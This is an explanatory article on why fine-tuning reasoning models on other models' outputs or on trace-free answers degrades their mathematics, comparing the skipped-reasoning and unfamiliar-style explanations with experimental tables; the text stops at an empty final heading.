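# Why narrow fine-tuning on non-native outputs can break reasoning models

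## Reasoning models, fine-tuning and whose outputs a model learns from

Fine-tuning a Qwen language model on a small Llama model's answers to everyday chat requests can make the Qwen model much worse at competition mathematics, even if the chat data contains no mathematics.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a modest set of examples of a behaviour the developer wants. Companies use it to teach a speciality or a house style, and safety researchers use it to remove a bad habit. Damage from fine-tuning matters most in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before a final answer. Writing out this reasoning gives them much of their skill on hard problems. But the fine-tuning data usually comes from someone else, often another model, and much of it contains no reasoning. Researchers agree that such data can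 do harm, but not on how it does so.

### Trace, answer and the tags between them

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, write a reasoning model's output as a pair, y = (r, a), where r is the reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through the problem, and a is the answer the user asked for. The model produces both in a single stream, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The model can therefore use whatever the trace contains when it writes the answer, but if the trace is empty, it has no earlier reasoning there to use.

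The chat template marks where the trace stops. It is a fixed pattern of marker text that software wraps around each turn of a conversation before the model reads it. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba used in many of these experiments, an opening tag and a closing tag enclose the trace. When a user switches reasoning off, the template writes an empty pair of tags at the start of the model's turn, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). The model then goes straight to the answer because it has trained on examples in this format.

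The template of Olmo-3-7B inserts the opening tag itself, which nudges the model to reason every time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use separate named channels for the trace and answer instead of tags, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These differences can distort measurements. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that separated the channels only when the experimenters had asked for reasoning. The smaller gpt-oss model wrote a trace regardless, in all 1,000 cases, so the scorer graded the trace and answer as one text and could not read 95 of the answers to logic problems.

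For this reason, Twist and colleagues assess the structure of a response separately from its correctness. A valid trace is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. An invalid trace may be empty (tags with nothing between them), missing (no trace to extract) or truncated (a trace that begins but never properly ends). The valid reasoning rate is the share of responses with a valid trace, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

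Traces take time and money to generate, so developers limit them with a token budget, which caps how many tokens the model may generate. OpenAI's guide for developers warns that reasoning tokens count towards its output cap, so a response can hit the cap before any visible answer appears. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes software that cuts off the trace at a length the user has set and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer from the reasoning it has so far. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models never ended the trace on a non-trivial fraction of prompts. These models scored near zero without a cap, so the Mellum2 team forced them to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. A low score after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the model reached its token limit before answering.

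A reasoning-effort setting, by contrast, is an instruction to reason more or less, without a fixed length. The gpt-oss models read it from a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. OpenAI tested the larger of them at three levels on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. Without tools, accuracy was 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. On MMLU, a broad test that depends more on knowledge, going from low to high effort raised accuracy only from 85.9% to 90.0%. Newer models can do a lot with very little reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort used 14 reasoning tokens on average and got 94.9% of single attempts right.

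### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a model learns to reproduce given example outputs, token by token. The model in training is the student. If another model wrote the outputs, that model is the teacher. For a prompt x and an example output y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss that training tries to reduce is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the dataset, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set it out. Here p is the probability the student gives to the example's next token after reading the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. When the data include reasoning, y is the trace followed by the answer, and every token of both counts. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. A token that carries the mathematics and a token that only sets the tone enter it in the same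 way.

Surprising tokens dominate the sum. Take an invented example in which the teacher's output is five tokens long, "Alright, x is 4", and the student would normally open some other way:

| Token | Alright | , | x | is | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Negative log-probability | 4.605 | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.105 | 0.051 |

The total loss is about 5.09, and the first token supplies 90% of it. This slightly overstates the imbalance, because the weights change according to the gradient, and the size of the gradient on each token's raw score is 1 − p. That is 0.99 for "Alright" and 0.45 for the other four tokens combined, so the first token still accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. The student already gave the right number a probability of 0.95, so it mostly learns from this example to begin with "Alright". If the student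 had written the text itself, it would already have assigned most of the tokens a high probability, and the loss would have started low.

Developers can change how much each token counts in the training loss. Yu and colleagues give a general form of the loss that multiplies each token's log-probability by a weight, and they survey schemes for choosing the weights. One of them, TALR, shrinks a token's weight exponentially as its loss rises, which would reduce the weight of "Alright" almost to zero. Loss masking, the crudest scheme, sets the weight of chosen tokens to zero, so they still serve as context but the student isn't trained to predict them.

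It is common to mask the prompt during fine-tuning, and the reasoning trace can be masked too. When the training data have an empty trace, Twist and colleagues mask it so that the student is not directly trained to reproduce it. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related experiment on a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. The training examples kept the model's own traces, but the loss was computed only on the final decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of evaluation examples, though it did not improve on the hard cases.

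Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the model move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper method that many of the experiments use. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries and A has the same, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the student is identical to the original model when training begins. A constant, α/r, scales BA. After training, the developer can add the scaled BA to W₀ so that the model runs no slower than before.

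Training so few numbers doesn't guarantee that any harm will be slight, because the product BA still fills all 16.8 million positions and its entries can grow as large as training drives them. LoRA restricts the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions it can take. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a result obtained with LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

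### Forgetting, and a measure of distance

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model loses earlier abilities because it is trained on something new. SFT can cause this because its loss measures only how well the model fits the examples in the dataset. A student trained on chat answers can therefore get worse at algebra while its loss falls.

One remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. This needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same possible tokens,

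KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as p puts weight on tokens that q considers unlikely. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is 0.51. Computed the other way round it is 0.37, so a reported figure means little unless the direction comes with it. It also depends on the prompts. Two models can agree closely on chat requests and still differ a great deal on olympiad problems.

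Yu and colleagues list several versions of the remedy, including a plain KL penalty in the loss and a strict limit on how far each round of training may move the model.

### On-model is not the same as on-policy

Training outputs are on-model if the student generated them and off-model if they came from another model or a person. On-policy data are the subset of on-model data sampled from the current version of the student, under the same prompt it trains on.

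Data can easily be on-model without being on-policy. Suppose researchers instruct a model to talk like a pirate, collect its answers to ordinary questions, then delete the pirate instruction and train the same model on the answers. The data are on-model because the student wrote every word, but they are off-policy because without the instruction the student would hardly ever open with "Arr", so the loss on that word is as high as it was on "Alright" above. On-policy data also become off-policy during training, because after enough updates the student is a slightly different model and the text it wrote beforehand no longer samples its current behaviour.

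The distinction matters in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026). They had a small Qwen model rewrite responses drafted by GPT-4.1, then trained the Qwen model on its own rewrites. Most researchers would call such data off-policy, yet training on it preserved more of the Qwen model's accuracy than training on GPT-4.1's rewrites of the same drafts. De la Fuente and Conmy concluded that the useful question was whether the model being trained had written the reasoning itself.

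*Qwen3 Technical Report* describes distilling the smaller Qwen3 models from larger teachers in two phases. In the first, off-policy phase, the student trained on stored teacher outputs. In the second, on-policy phase, the student wrote the responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising the KL divergence between them. So even when a student writes all of its own training text, the training target can come from another model.

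When the Qwen team taught the larger Qwen3 models to answer without reasoning, it mixed in examples with reasoning. It generated those examples with the model being trained, so that the extra supervised fine-tuning would not compromise performance.

Outputs are "non-native" to a student model if they are off-model or if they have a format, length or level of effort that the student would not use by itself. An answer with no reasoning trace is non-native to a model that normally reasons, even if that model wrote the answer.

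### The tests that recur

Six benchmarks come up often. The scores below are percentages for the largest Qwen3 model in 2025, tested with its reasoning on and off. Comparing the two scores roughly shows how much each benchmark depends on the reasoning trace.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 71.1 | 62.9 |
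| MATH-500 | 500 competition-style mathematics problems | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | not reported | not reported |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across 57 academic and professional subjects | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | 83.4 | 83.2 |

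The MMLU figures are for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version. The LiveCodeBench gap is not a clean comparison, because the Qwen team loosened the prompt when reasoning was on. Still, the effect of turning reasoning off varies widely between benchmarks. On AIME 2025 the model's score fell from 81.5% to 24.7%, while on IFEval it hardly changed. A developer who checked a fine-tuned model only on IFEval and MMLU could miss that it had stopped reasoning entirely. Losing the reasoning trace by accident might change scores by different amounts, because Qwen3 was specifically trained to answer without one. The best models of late 2026 score well above these figures, but many of the fine-tuning experiments use open models of about this generation.

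### Four explanations

The skipped-reasoning explanation, which Twist and colleagues support, is that a student trained on answers with no reasoning trace learns to leave the trace out. The unfamiliar-reasoning explanation is that the student still reasons, but in the teacher's way, which it has had little practice with. A third explanation is that the model loses more of its ability the more its outputs change from the original model's. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* offers some support for this. It found that off-policy SFT substantially shifts a model's outputs and internal representations, while on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, preserves its general structure. The shared-weights explanation is that the new behaviour and the old skill may depend on the same weights, so that learning the new behaviour overwrites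 part of the old skill. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

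## The view that models learn to skip their reasoning

Most companies record their decisions but not the thinking behind them. For example, a support team logs the category of each complaint, and a hospital logs a billing code for each visit. Li and Debnath (2026) point out in *Preserving the trace* that fine-tuning usually uses records like these, which pair each question directly with an answer. According to the skipped-reasoning explanation, a model trained on them learns to answer without reasoning first, and then fails on problems that it could solve only by working through them.

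### How the loss rewards an empty trace

Li and Debnath, of the cloud company Crusoe, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 7,800 messages from bank customers, each labelled with one of 77 intents. One of their training targets is nine tokens long, and three of those tokens form an empty reasoning block. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of all nine, so a third of that example's training signal trains the model to close its reasoning trace as soon as it opens. After one pass through the data, the valid reasoning rate fell from 100% to 0% with every random seed and LoRA rank they tried.

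An empty block is easy to learn because it is the same in every example. Suppose a student normally has a 0.001 probability of closing its trace immediately. The loss on the closing tag is then 6.9, the gradient is close to its maximum, and every example raises the probability of the same token in the same position. The answers differ between examples, so their gradients partly cancel.

Leaving the tags out of the training data doesn't remove the problem. The first word of the answer then takes the place of the opening tag, so training the model to produce that word makes the tag less likely. Google's Gemma-4 has a template that adds no reasoning block when an example has no reasoning, and Li and Debnath found that Gemma-4 lost its traces too.

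Google Cloud treats skipped reasoning as normal and advises customers who fine-tune its Gemini models to turn the thinking budget off or set it to its lowest value, because the tuned model "omits the thinking process" and can do the tuned task without it. This advice is sensible if the model does only that task, but skipping the reasoning becomes a problem when the same model also has to do mathematics.

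### Four models trained on chemistry

Twist and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this explanation. They call the effect reasoning-trace collapse, meaning that a model gradually loses its ability to produce valid traces as it is fine-tuned. They used four open models that had learned to reason in different ways. Two were Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, introduced above. Llama-R1-8B is a Llama model that learned to reason mainly from text written by DeepSeek-R1, and Nemotron-7B is an older Qwen model that NVIDIA adapted by training it on worked reasoning.

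The training data were 2,674 chemistry questions. Each target response gave an explanation and then the final answer, with no separate trace, so a model that dropped its trace could still do some of its working in the visible answer. Twist and colleagues trained each model with LoRA at rank 16 for three passes through the data, or about 2,000 steps of four examples each. Every 100 steps they tested it on 256 questions from each of three sources: unseen chemistry questions, GSM8K, and EvalPlus, a set of short Python programming problems. They ran everything twice with different random seeds and averaged the results.

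Twist and colleagues sorted the responses into the four outcomes described earlier (valid, empty, missing and truncated) and added a second measure of accuracy, counting only responses with a valid trace. They treat a drop in the valid reasoning rate with steady conditional accuracy as the sign of collapse, because it means the model still reasons well when it reasons, but does so less often.

They also compared two formats for examples with no trace, one with an empty reasoning block before the answer and one without the block. The table gives percentages before and after training. With 256 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way.

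| Model | Block in the training data | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid rate | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid rate | GSM8K accuracy given a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | before training | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| | empty (default) | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 | 98.4 |
| | none | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | before training | 34.0 | 73.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
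| | empty | 51.4 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 93.2 |
| | none (default) | 53.5 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama-R1-8B | before training | 32.4 | 57.4 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 89.2 |
| | empty | 43.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 100.0 | 70.1 |
| | none (default) | 54.5 | 0.2 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 76.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | before training | 23.8 | 83.6 | 96.5 | 99.6 | 96.9 |
| | empty | 22.9 | 61.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 93.9 |
| | none (default) | 19.9 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 92.2 |

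On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B ended with no valid traces in either format, while their accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 50%. A developer tracking only chemistry accuracy would have thought the training had succeeded. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate on chemistry fell quickly, to about 10% by step 400 (roughly 1,600 examples) and to zero by step 700. A lower learning rate generally preserved the traces for longer, but the models then learned less chemistry.

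Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions when its training data had empty blocks, and on almost none when the data had no blocks. On GSM8K, the format mattered for three of the four models. Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B kept more of their traces after training with empty blocks, while Qwen3-8B kept more after training without blocks.

In all three cases, the better format was the one the model's own template does not use by default. Twist and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume the default is protective. For Qwen3-8B, a plausible reason is that Qwen3 writes an empty block when a user switches reasoning off, so training on empty blocks without that instruction may teach the model to leave reasoning off everywhere. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the other two models.

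Traces disappeared mostly on questions like those in the training data. In single-seed runs, after Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics word problems with empty blocks, its valid traces vanished on GSM8K and chemistry but largely survived on programming. When they trained it on code, the clearest collapse was on programming. Training Nemotron-7B on chemistry barely affected its traces on GSM8K. These results fit the view that a model learns not to reason on a particular kind of question. That view fits less well with large losses on problems far from the training data, which most need explaining.

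### What a missing trace costs

Qwen3-8B's result on GSM8K looks like the clearest case of skipping doing harm outside the training subject. Its accuracy fell by 16 points, yet it was still right 98% of the time when it wrote a valid trace. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

accuracy = V × (accuracy with a valid trace) + (1 − V) × (accuracy on the rest),

where V is the valid reasoning rate. With rounded figures this is 0.80 = 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × (accuracy on the rest), so accuracy on the rest is about 53%. The unrounded figures give 51%. On this reading, a response without a valid trace was right only about half the time.

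But the rest is a mixture of responses with empty traces (21.7% of all responses) and truncated ones (18.2%). A truncated response scores zero because it has no separable answer to mark. The Olmo-3-7B results confirm this. All of that model's invalid traces on GSM8K were truncated, and its valid rate multiplied by its conditional accuracy (0.449 × 0.922) gives 41.4%, exactly its overall accuracy. Qwen3-8B's correct answers among the rest must therefore all have come from responses with empty traces, about 93% of which were correct.

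So skipping its reasoning barely lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K. Truncated traces rose from 1.6% to 18.2% of responses, which is enough to explain the whole fall in accuracy. The 93% may overstate how well the model does without reasoning if it skipped mainly on easy problems. Even so, grade-school arithmetic is a poor test of how much a missing trace hurts accuracy, because Qwen3-8B can do most of it without one.

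Harder mathematics makes a better test, and here the explanation has its strongest support. AWS's *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova* reports experiments on Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's commercial models. On a mathematics benchmark the original model scored 70% with reasoning on and 12.9% with it off. AWS fine-tuned it on three datasets without traces and then tested it with reasoning on:

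| Training data | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% |
| Medical multiple-choice questions | 0% |
| Records of congressional hearings | 6.3% |
| Scanned invoices | 9.6% |

None of these datasets teaches mathematics, and all three models did about as badly as the original did with its reasoning off. In another experiment, AWS varied the share of training examples that had traces. Mathematics accuracy fell from 68% to about 3% as the share shrank, which is what this explanation predicts. Once a quarter or less of the examples had traces, the median response contained no reasoning tokens, compared with 1,254 for the original model.

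However, all three scores are below the 12.9% that the original model scored without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning can bring a model down to that level but should not take it any lower, so something besides the missing trace did part of the damage. The model trained on multiple-choice questions may have picked up an answer format that is useless for mathematics.

### Taking the empty trace out of the loss

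If the loss on the empty block causes the collapse, removing that loss should prevent it. Twist and colleagues tested this by masking the empty block alone, and by masking the prompt as well so that only the answer contributed to the loss. They also tried supplying the missing reasoning by giving GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, each question with its correct answer and having it write a short summary of the steps between them. This produced usable traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples, and the other 266 stayed without one.

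The next table gives GSM8K accuracy at the end of training, with the valid reasoning rate in brackets.

| Model | Empty block in the loss | Empty block masked | Block and prompt masked | Teacher-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 (60.2) | 96.5 (99.8) | 96.5 (99.6) | 96.7 (99.6) |
| Nemotron-7B | 93.0 (99.8) | 94.7 (100.0) | 92.6 (100.0) | 92.8 (100.0) |
| Llama-R1-8B | 70.1 (100.0) | 71.7 (100.0) | 77.5 (99.0) | 68.4 (100.0) |
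| Olmo-3-7B | 74.8 (79.7) | 64.8 (69.3) | 49.8 (52.5) | 21.1 (21.9) |

For Qwen3-8B this is close to a controlled experiment. The examples and answers were the same, and masking a few tokens in each example fully restored performance and eliminated both the empty and the truncated traces. Training on the block must therefore have caused both, although it is not obvious how learning to write an empty trace would lead a model to leave other traces unfinished.

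Masking also restored most of the reasoning traces on chemistry. Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for 81% of questions with the block masked and 83% with the prompt masked too. But its chemistry accuracy was 43% and 45%, compared with 54% when it had learned to skip its reasoning. Teacher-written traces did better than masking on both measures, with 99% valid traces and 51% accuracy.

Developers already use this remedy. ms-swift's *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to a popular fine-tuning toolkit, recommends either ignoring the loss on empty blocks or adding Qwen3's "/no_think" instruction to every training prompt. With the instruction, the student learns to answer directly when a user asks it to, which it could already do, so training is less likely to change its behavior on other prompts. Qwen's own documentation gives the same two options. But masking works only if the template writes an empty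 block. Li and Debnath found nothing to mask in the templates of Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b, so a developer has to check how each example will look before training.

### Where skipping does not explain the loss

Olmo-3-7B's results are the hardest to explain under this view. If the loss on the empty block caused the damage, masking it should have helped. Instead, GSM8K accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, and to 50% with the prompt masked as well. Teacher-written traces should have helped even more, since nine in ten examples then included reasoning before the answer, but they produced the worst result. Only 22% of the model's GSM8K responses had a valid trace, and accuracy was 21%, down from 96.5% before training.

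In the run that Twist and colleagues examined closely, 79% of the model's GSM8K responses were truncated. None of these had reached the token limit; the model ended its turn before closing the trace. Some of them could still be cases of skipped reasoning, because Olmo-3-7B's template opens the trace automatically, so a response that gave the answer straight away and stopped would be counted as truncated. This explanation is less plausible for a model trained on traces that had closing tags. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with supervised fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

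In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of the problem. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions and answers without reasoning traces. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. They blame the loss, which favours short outputs when the examples are short. The average response was still long, though, so on average the model was still reasoning, but less than before.

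Skipping doesn't seem to explain Llama-R1-8B's loss of accuracy. After training with empty blocks, the model wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K question, but its accuracy still fell from 86% to 70%. After training with teacher-written traces, it again wrote a valid trace every time, and its accuracy was 68%. These traces may have been shorter or worse than before. Qwen3-8B fits the skipping view better. Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces from before training and 100 from after, and it judged 94% and 92% of them correct. The valid traces it still wrote after training were therefore about as good as before, as the skipping view predicts.

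A more direct test is to open the trace for the model and see whether its accuracy returns. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) did this with versions of Qwen3.5-9B that had trained on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One had trained on 4,480 solutions once each, and another on 579 solutions about eight times each. Both solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then briefly trained both on everyday instructions at a high learning rate, after which neither opened a trace by itself. When Sheikh opened it for them, the first model still solved 94.7% of the problems, but the second solved only 59.3%. The instruction data had taught both models to skip their reasoning. That was the only damage to the first model, while the second also often stopped reasoning after a few lines or repeated itself.

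Some models get worse at mathematics even though they have no separate reasoning trace to skip. The ordinary chat models in the LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* do all their working in the visible answer, and some still got much worse at competition mathematics after training on a small Llama model's chat replies. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training on good traces can also make a model worse at mathematics, even when it moves the model towards correct reasoning.

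## The view that models are pushed into an unfamiliar way of reasoning

In May 2026, Sebastian Prasanna, Dylan Xu, Alek Westover, Julian Stastny and Vivek Hebbar, who ran the experiments on chat models with no reasoning trace to skip, proposed an explanation for the damage. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the model has practised reasoning only in its own style. On their account, fine-tuning on another model's text replaces this style with the other model's, so the model still has its mathematical knowledge but reasons in a way it has never practised on hard problems.

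Prasanna and colleagues use "reasoning style" to mean a model's habits when reasoning, such as its usual phrases, the order of its steps, how it breaks up a problem and what it checks. Qwen models, for example, write mathematics in LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) and markdown (simple marks for headings and bold text), and often use the same formatting in everyday chat. Llama-8B rarely uses it in chat. After training on Llama-8B's chat answers, the Qwen models stopped formatting their mathematics this way. The formatting may not have helped them solve problems, but its loss suggests that less visible habits may have changed too.

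### Losses that grow with the length of the working

Prasanna and colleagues collected a teacher's answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests, and trained a student on them with LoRA. The students included Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, and the teachers ranged from Llama-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The team then tested each student on 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and Olympiads, a set of harder competition problems.

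The students mostly kept their original scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and Olympiads, and how much worse depended heavily on the pairing of student and teacher. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels. Alpaca includes some simple mathematics, but filtering it out and retraining made no difference.

An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a competition problem takes many steps. Suppose a student gets each step right 99% of the time before fine-tuning and 97% afterwards, and one wrong step ruins the solution. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 86% on a five-step problem, and from 67% to 30% on a forty-step problem. This pattern fits the style explanation, since a student working in a clumsy style could easily make slightly more mistakes per step. It also fits other explanations, because a student damaged in some other way could make more mistakes per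 step too, and one that cut its working short would also fail most on long problems.

### Whether students copy a weak teacher

A student might do worse simply because it imitates a weaker model. Chat answers contain no olympiad problems, but they may still reveal how capable the model that wrote them is, and a student could fit them better by writing as a weaker model would.

But Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than they are. Prasanna and colleagues also fitted a line relating each student's loss to the performance gap between teacher and student. The line predicts substantial loss even when the two are equally good, and it reaches zero loss only at a gap of −0.13. This apparently means the line predicts harm unless the teacher beats the student by at least about 13 percentage points.

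Most of that relationship came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and tend to damage the students that learn from them. Without the Llama models, the correlation was 0.389, so the performance gap accounted for about 15% of the variation in loss. A weak teacher may add to the damage, but it can't be the main cause for the other models.

De la Fuente and Conmy reached a similar conclusion by having several teachers rewrite the same drafts. Their student, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 73–74% on GPQA Diamond before training. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 57–60%. With rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, it scored 67.5% in one experiment and 69.4% in another, almost exactly the same as with its own rewrites. Whether the teacher came from the student's family seems to have mattered more than how capable the teacher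 was.

One of their checks does not fit the style explanation well, though. When they tested students on 400 mathematics problems, training somewhat reduced accuracy regardless of who had written the text. Another model's text did not clearly reduce it more, even though mathematics is where Prasanna and colleagues found the most damage.

### Whether surprising text does the damage

Another possibility is that training on text the student assigns a low probability causes large, erratic changes to its weights. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how improbable a text is to a model. A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half. The invented example "Alright, x is 4" has an average loss of 1.02 and a perplexity of 2.8.

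Prasanna and colleagues found that the perplexity of a teacher's answers was only weakly correlated with how much they harmed the student. They also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-8B. These lists had a higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm. Lists of numbers carry no reasoning style, so the team also counts this result as evidence for its explanation.

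Older experiments suggest the opposite. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on short Python problems and measured the average relative change in its scores on other tasks, including mathematics and science questions.

| Solutions used for training | Average perplexity | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
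| Reference solutions supplied with the dataset | 4.83 | −34.7% |
| Reference solutions reworded by the student | 1.69 | −5.3% |
| The student's own correct solutions | 1.16 | +3.1% |
| Reference solutions with surprising tokens masked | not reported | −0.2% |

For the last row, Wu and colleagues removed from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4 under the student model). This masked about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and almost eliminated the damage. De la Fuente and Conmy saw a smaller benefit in a newer model. Qwen3-32B scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond with no extra training, 48.0% after training on text by Claude Opus, and 63.3% after the same training with the 5% of tokens it had rated least likely masked.

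These results make the surprise explanation hard to dismiss, but they don't count against the style explanation, because a teacher's habits are likely to be among its most surprising tokens. In the invented example, the threshold of 2.5 would mask "Alright" and keep the other four tokens, so the student would learn from the mathematics but not from the teacher's way of opening a reply. Under either explanation, this should help. To separate the two, researchers would need to mask surprising style tokens in one run and surprising content tokens in another.

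Average perplexity may also be the wrong measure, because it doesn't separate two reasons a token can be improbable. The student may spread its probability over many tokens, or it may put most of it on a different token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict" and identifies it as a primary source of forgetting.

Number lists probably contain few such conflicts. If all 900 three-digit numbers are equally likely to come next, even a perfect predictor gives the right one a probability of 1/900, so training can't reduce the loss below 6.8 per number. Updates from different lists also largely cancel out, unlike updates from an opening the teacher often uses. So the number lists could be more surprising on average and still give the student less to unlearn. Counting confident conflicts might predict the damage better than perplexity does, but Prasanna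 and colleagues did not test this.

### Damage confined to one mode

Prasanna and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on another model's text acts like random noise in the weights, making the student slightly worse at everything. They trained students on an equal mix of the students' own answers and a teacher's, with a tag in the system prompt marking the students' answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. At test time, the students did worse at mathematics under the mode B tag but not under the mode A tag.

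Both tests used the same weights, so general noise would have lowered both scores. Repeating the experiment on two Qwen students with full fine-tuning produced the same split. Llama-70B got worse in both modes. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that its answers are hard to tell apart from Llama-8B's, but say it is unclear why that would matter only under full fine-tuning.

The experiment rules out indiscriminate noise, but it is weaker evidence of what the student learned in mode B. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes how a fixed prompt in the training data can tie almost any learned behaviour to that prompt. In some of its experiments, behaviour learned under Qwen's default system prompt was weaker when the model was tested under a generic one. A student that had learned to stop early, or to guess, could therefore show the same split between modes. Half of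 the training text was also the student's own, which may have protected mode A directly.

### Leaving the teacher's style out of the reasoning

Prasanna and colleagues offer five pieces of evidence for their explanation. They consider each one weak by itself but find them compelling together. One is the number lists. Two others show that a little text in the student's original style restores much of its ability. The remaining two come from attempts to stop the student from learning the teacher's style of reasoning at all.

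The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on another model's answers with reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the tests. The models' performance fell less than when the training text also shaped their reasoning. According to the style explanation, this is because the fine-tuning did not cover the reasoning traces, where these models do their mathematics.

The skipped-reasoning explanation is consistent with the same result if the models still started their reasoning traces, as Qwen3-8B did when Twist and colleagues masked the empty reasoning block. Training only on answers is not always safe, since AWS's Nova model collapsed when trained that way.

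The template also marks when reasoning is off, so the students could have tied whatever they learned to that marker, as they did with mode B. A better test would train the same students on the teacher's traces while masking the answers. If the style of reasoning causes the damage, this should hurt them more than training on the answers.

The team also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely and the other less likely. If the teacher writes both, its style appears in both responses and should largely cancel out. Training on such pairs did not degrade the students. This is weak evidence for the style explanation, because the students may have learned little from the pairs. The same method failed to teach a Qwen model to talk like a pirate. When one experimenter weakened the penalty that keeps the model close to its original,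 some pirate talk appeared, but the model also started producing garbage on mathematics problems.

### Asking for the teacher's style during training

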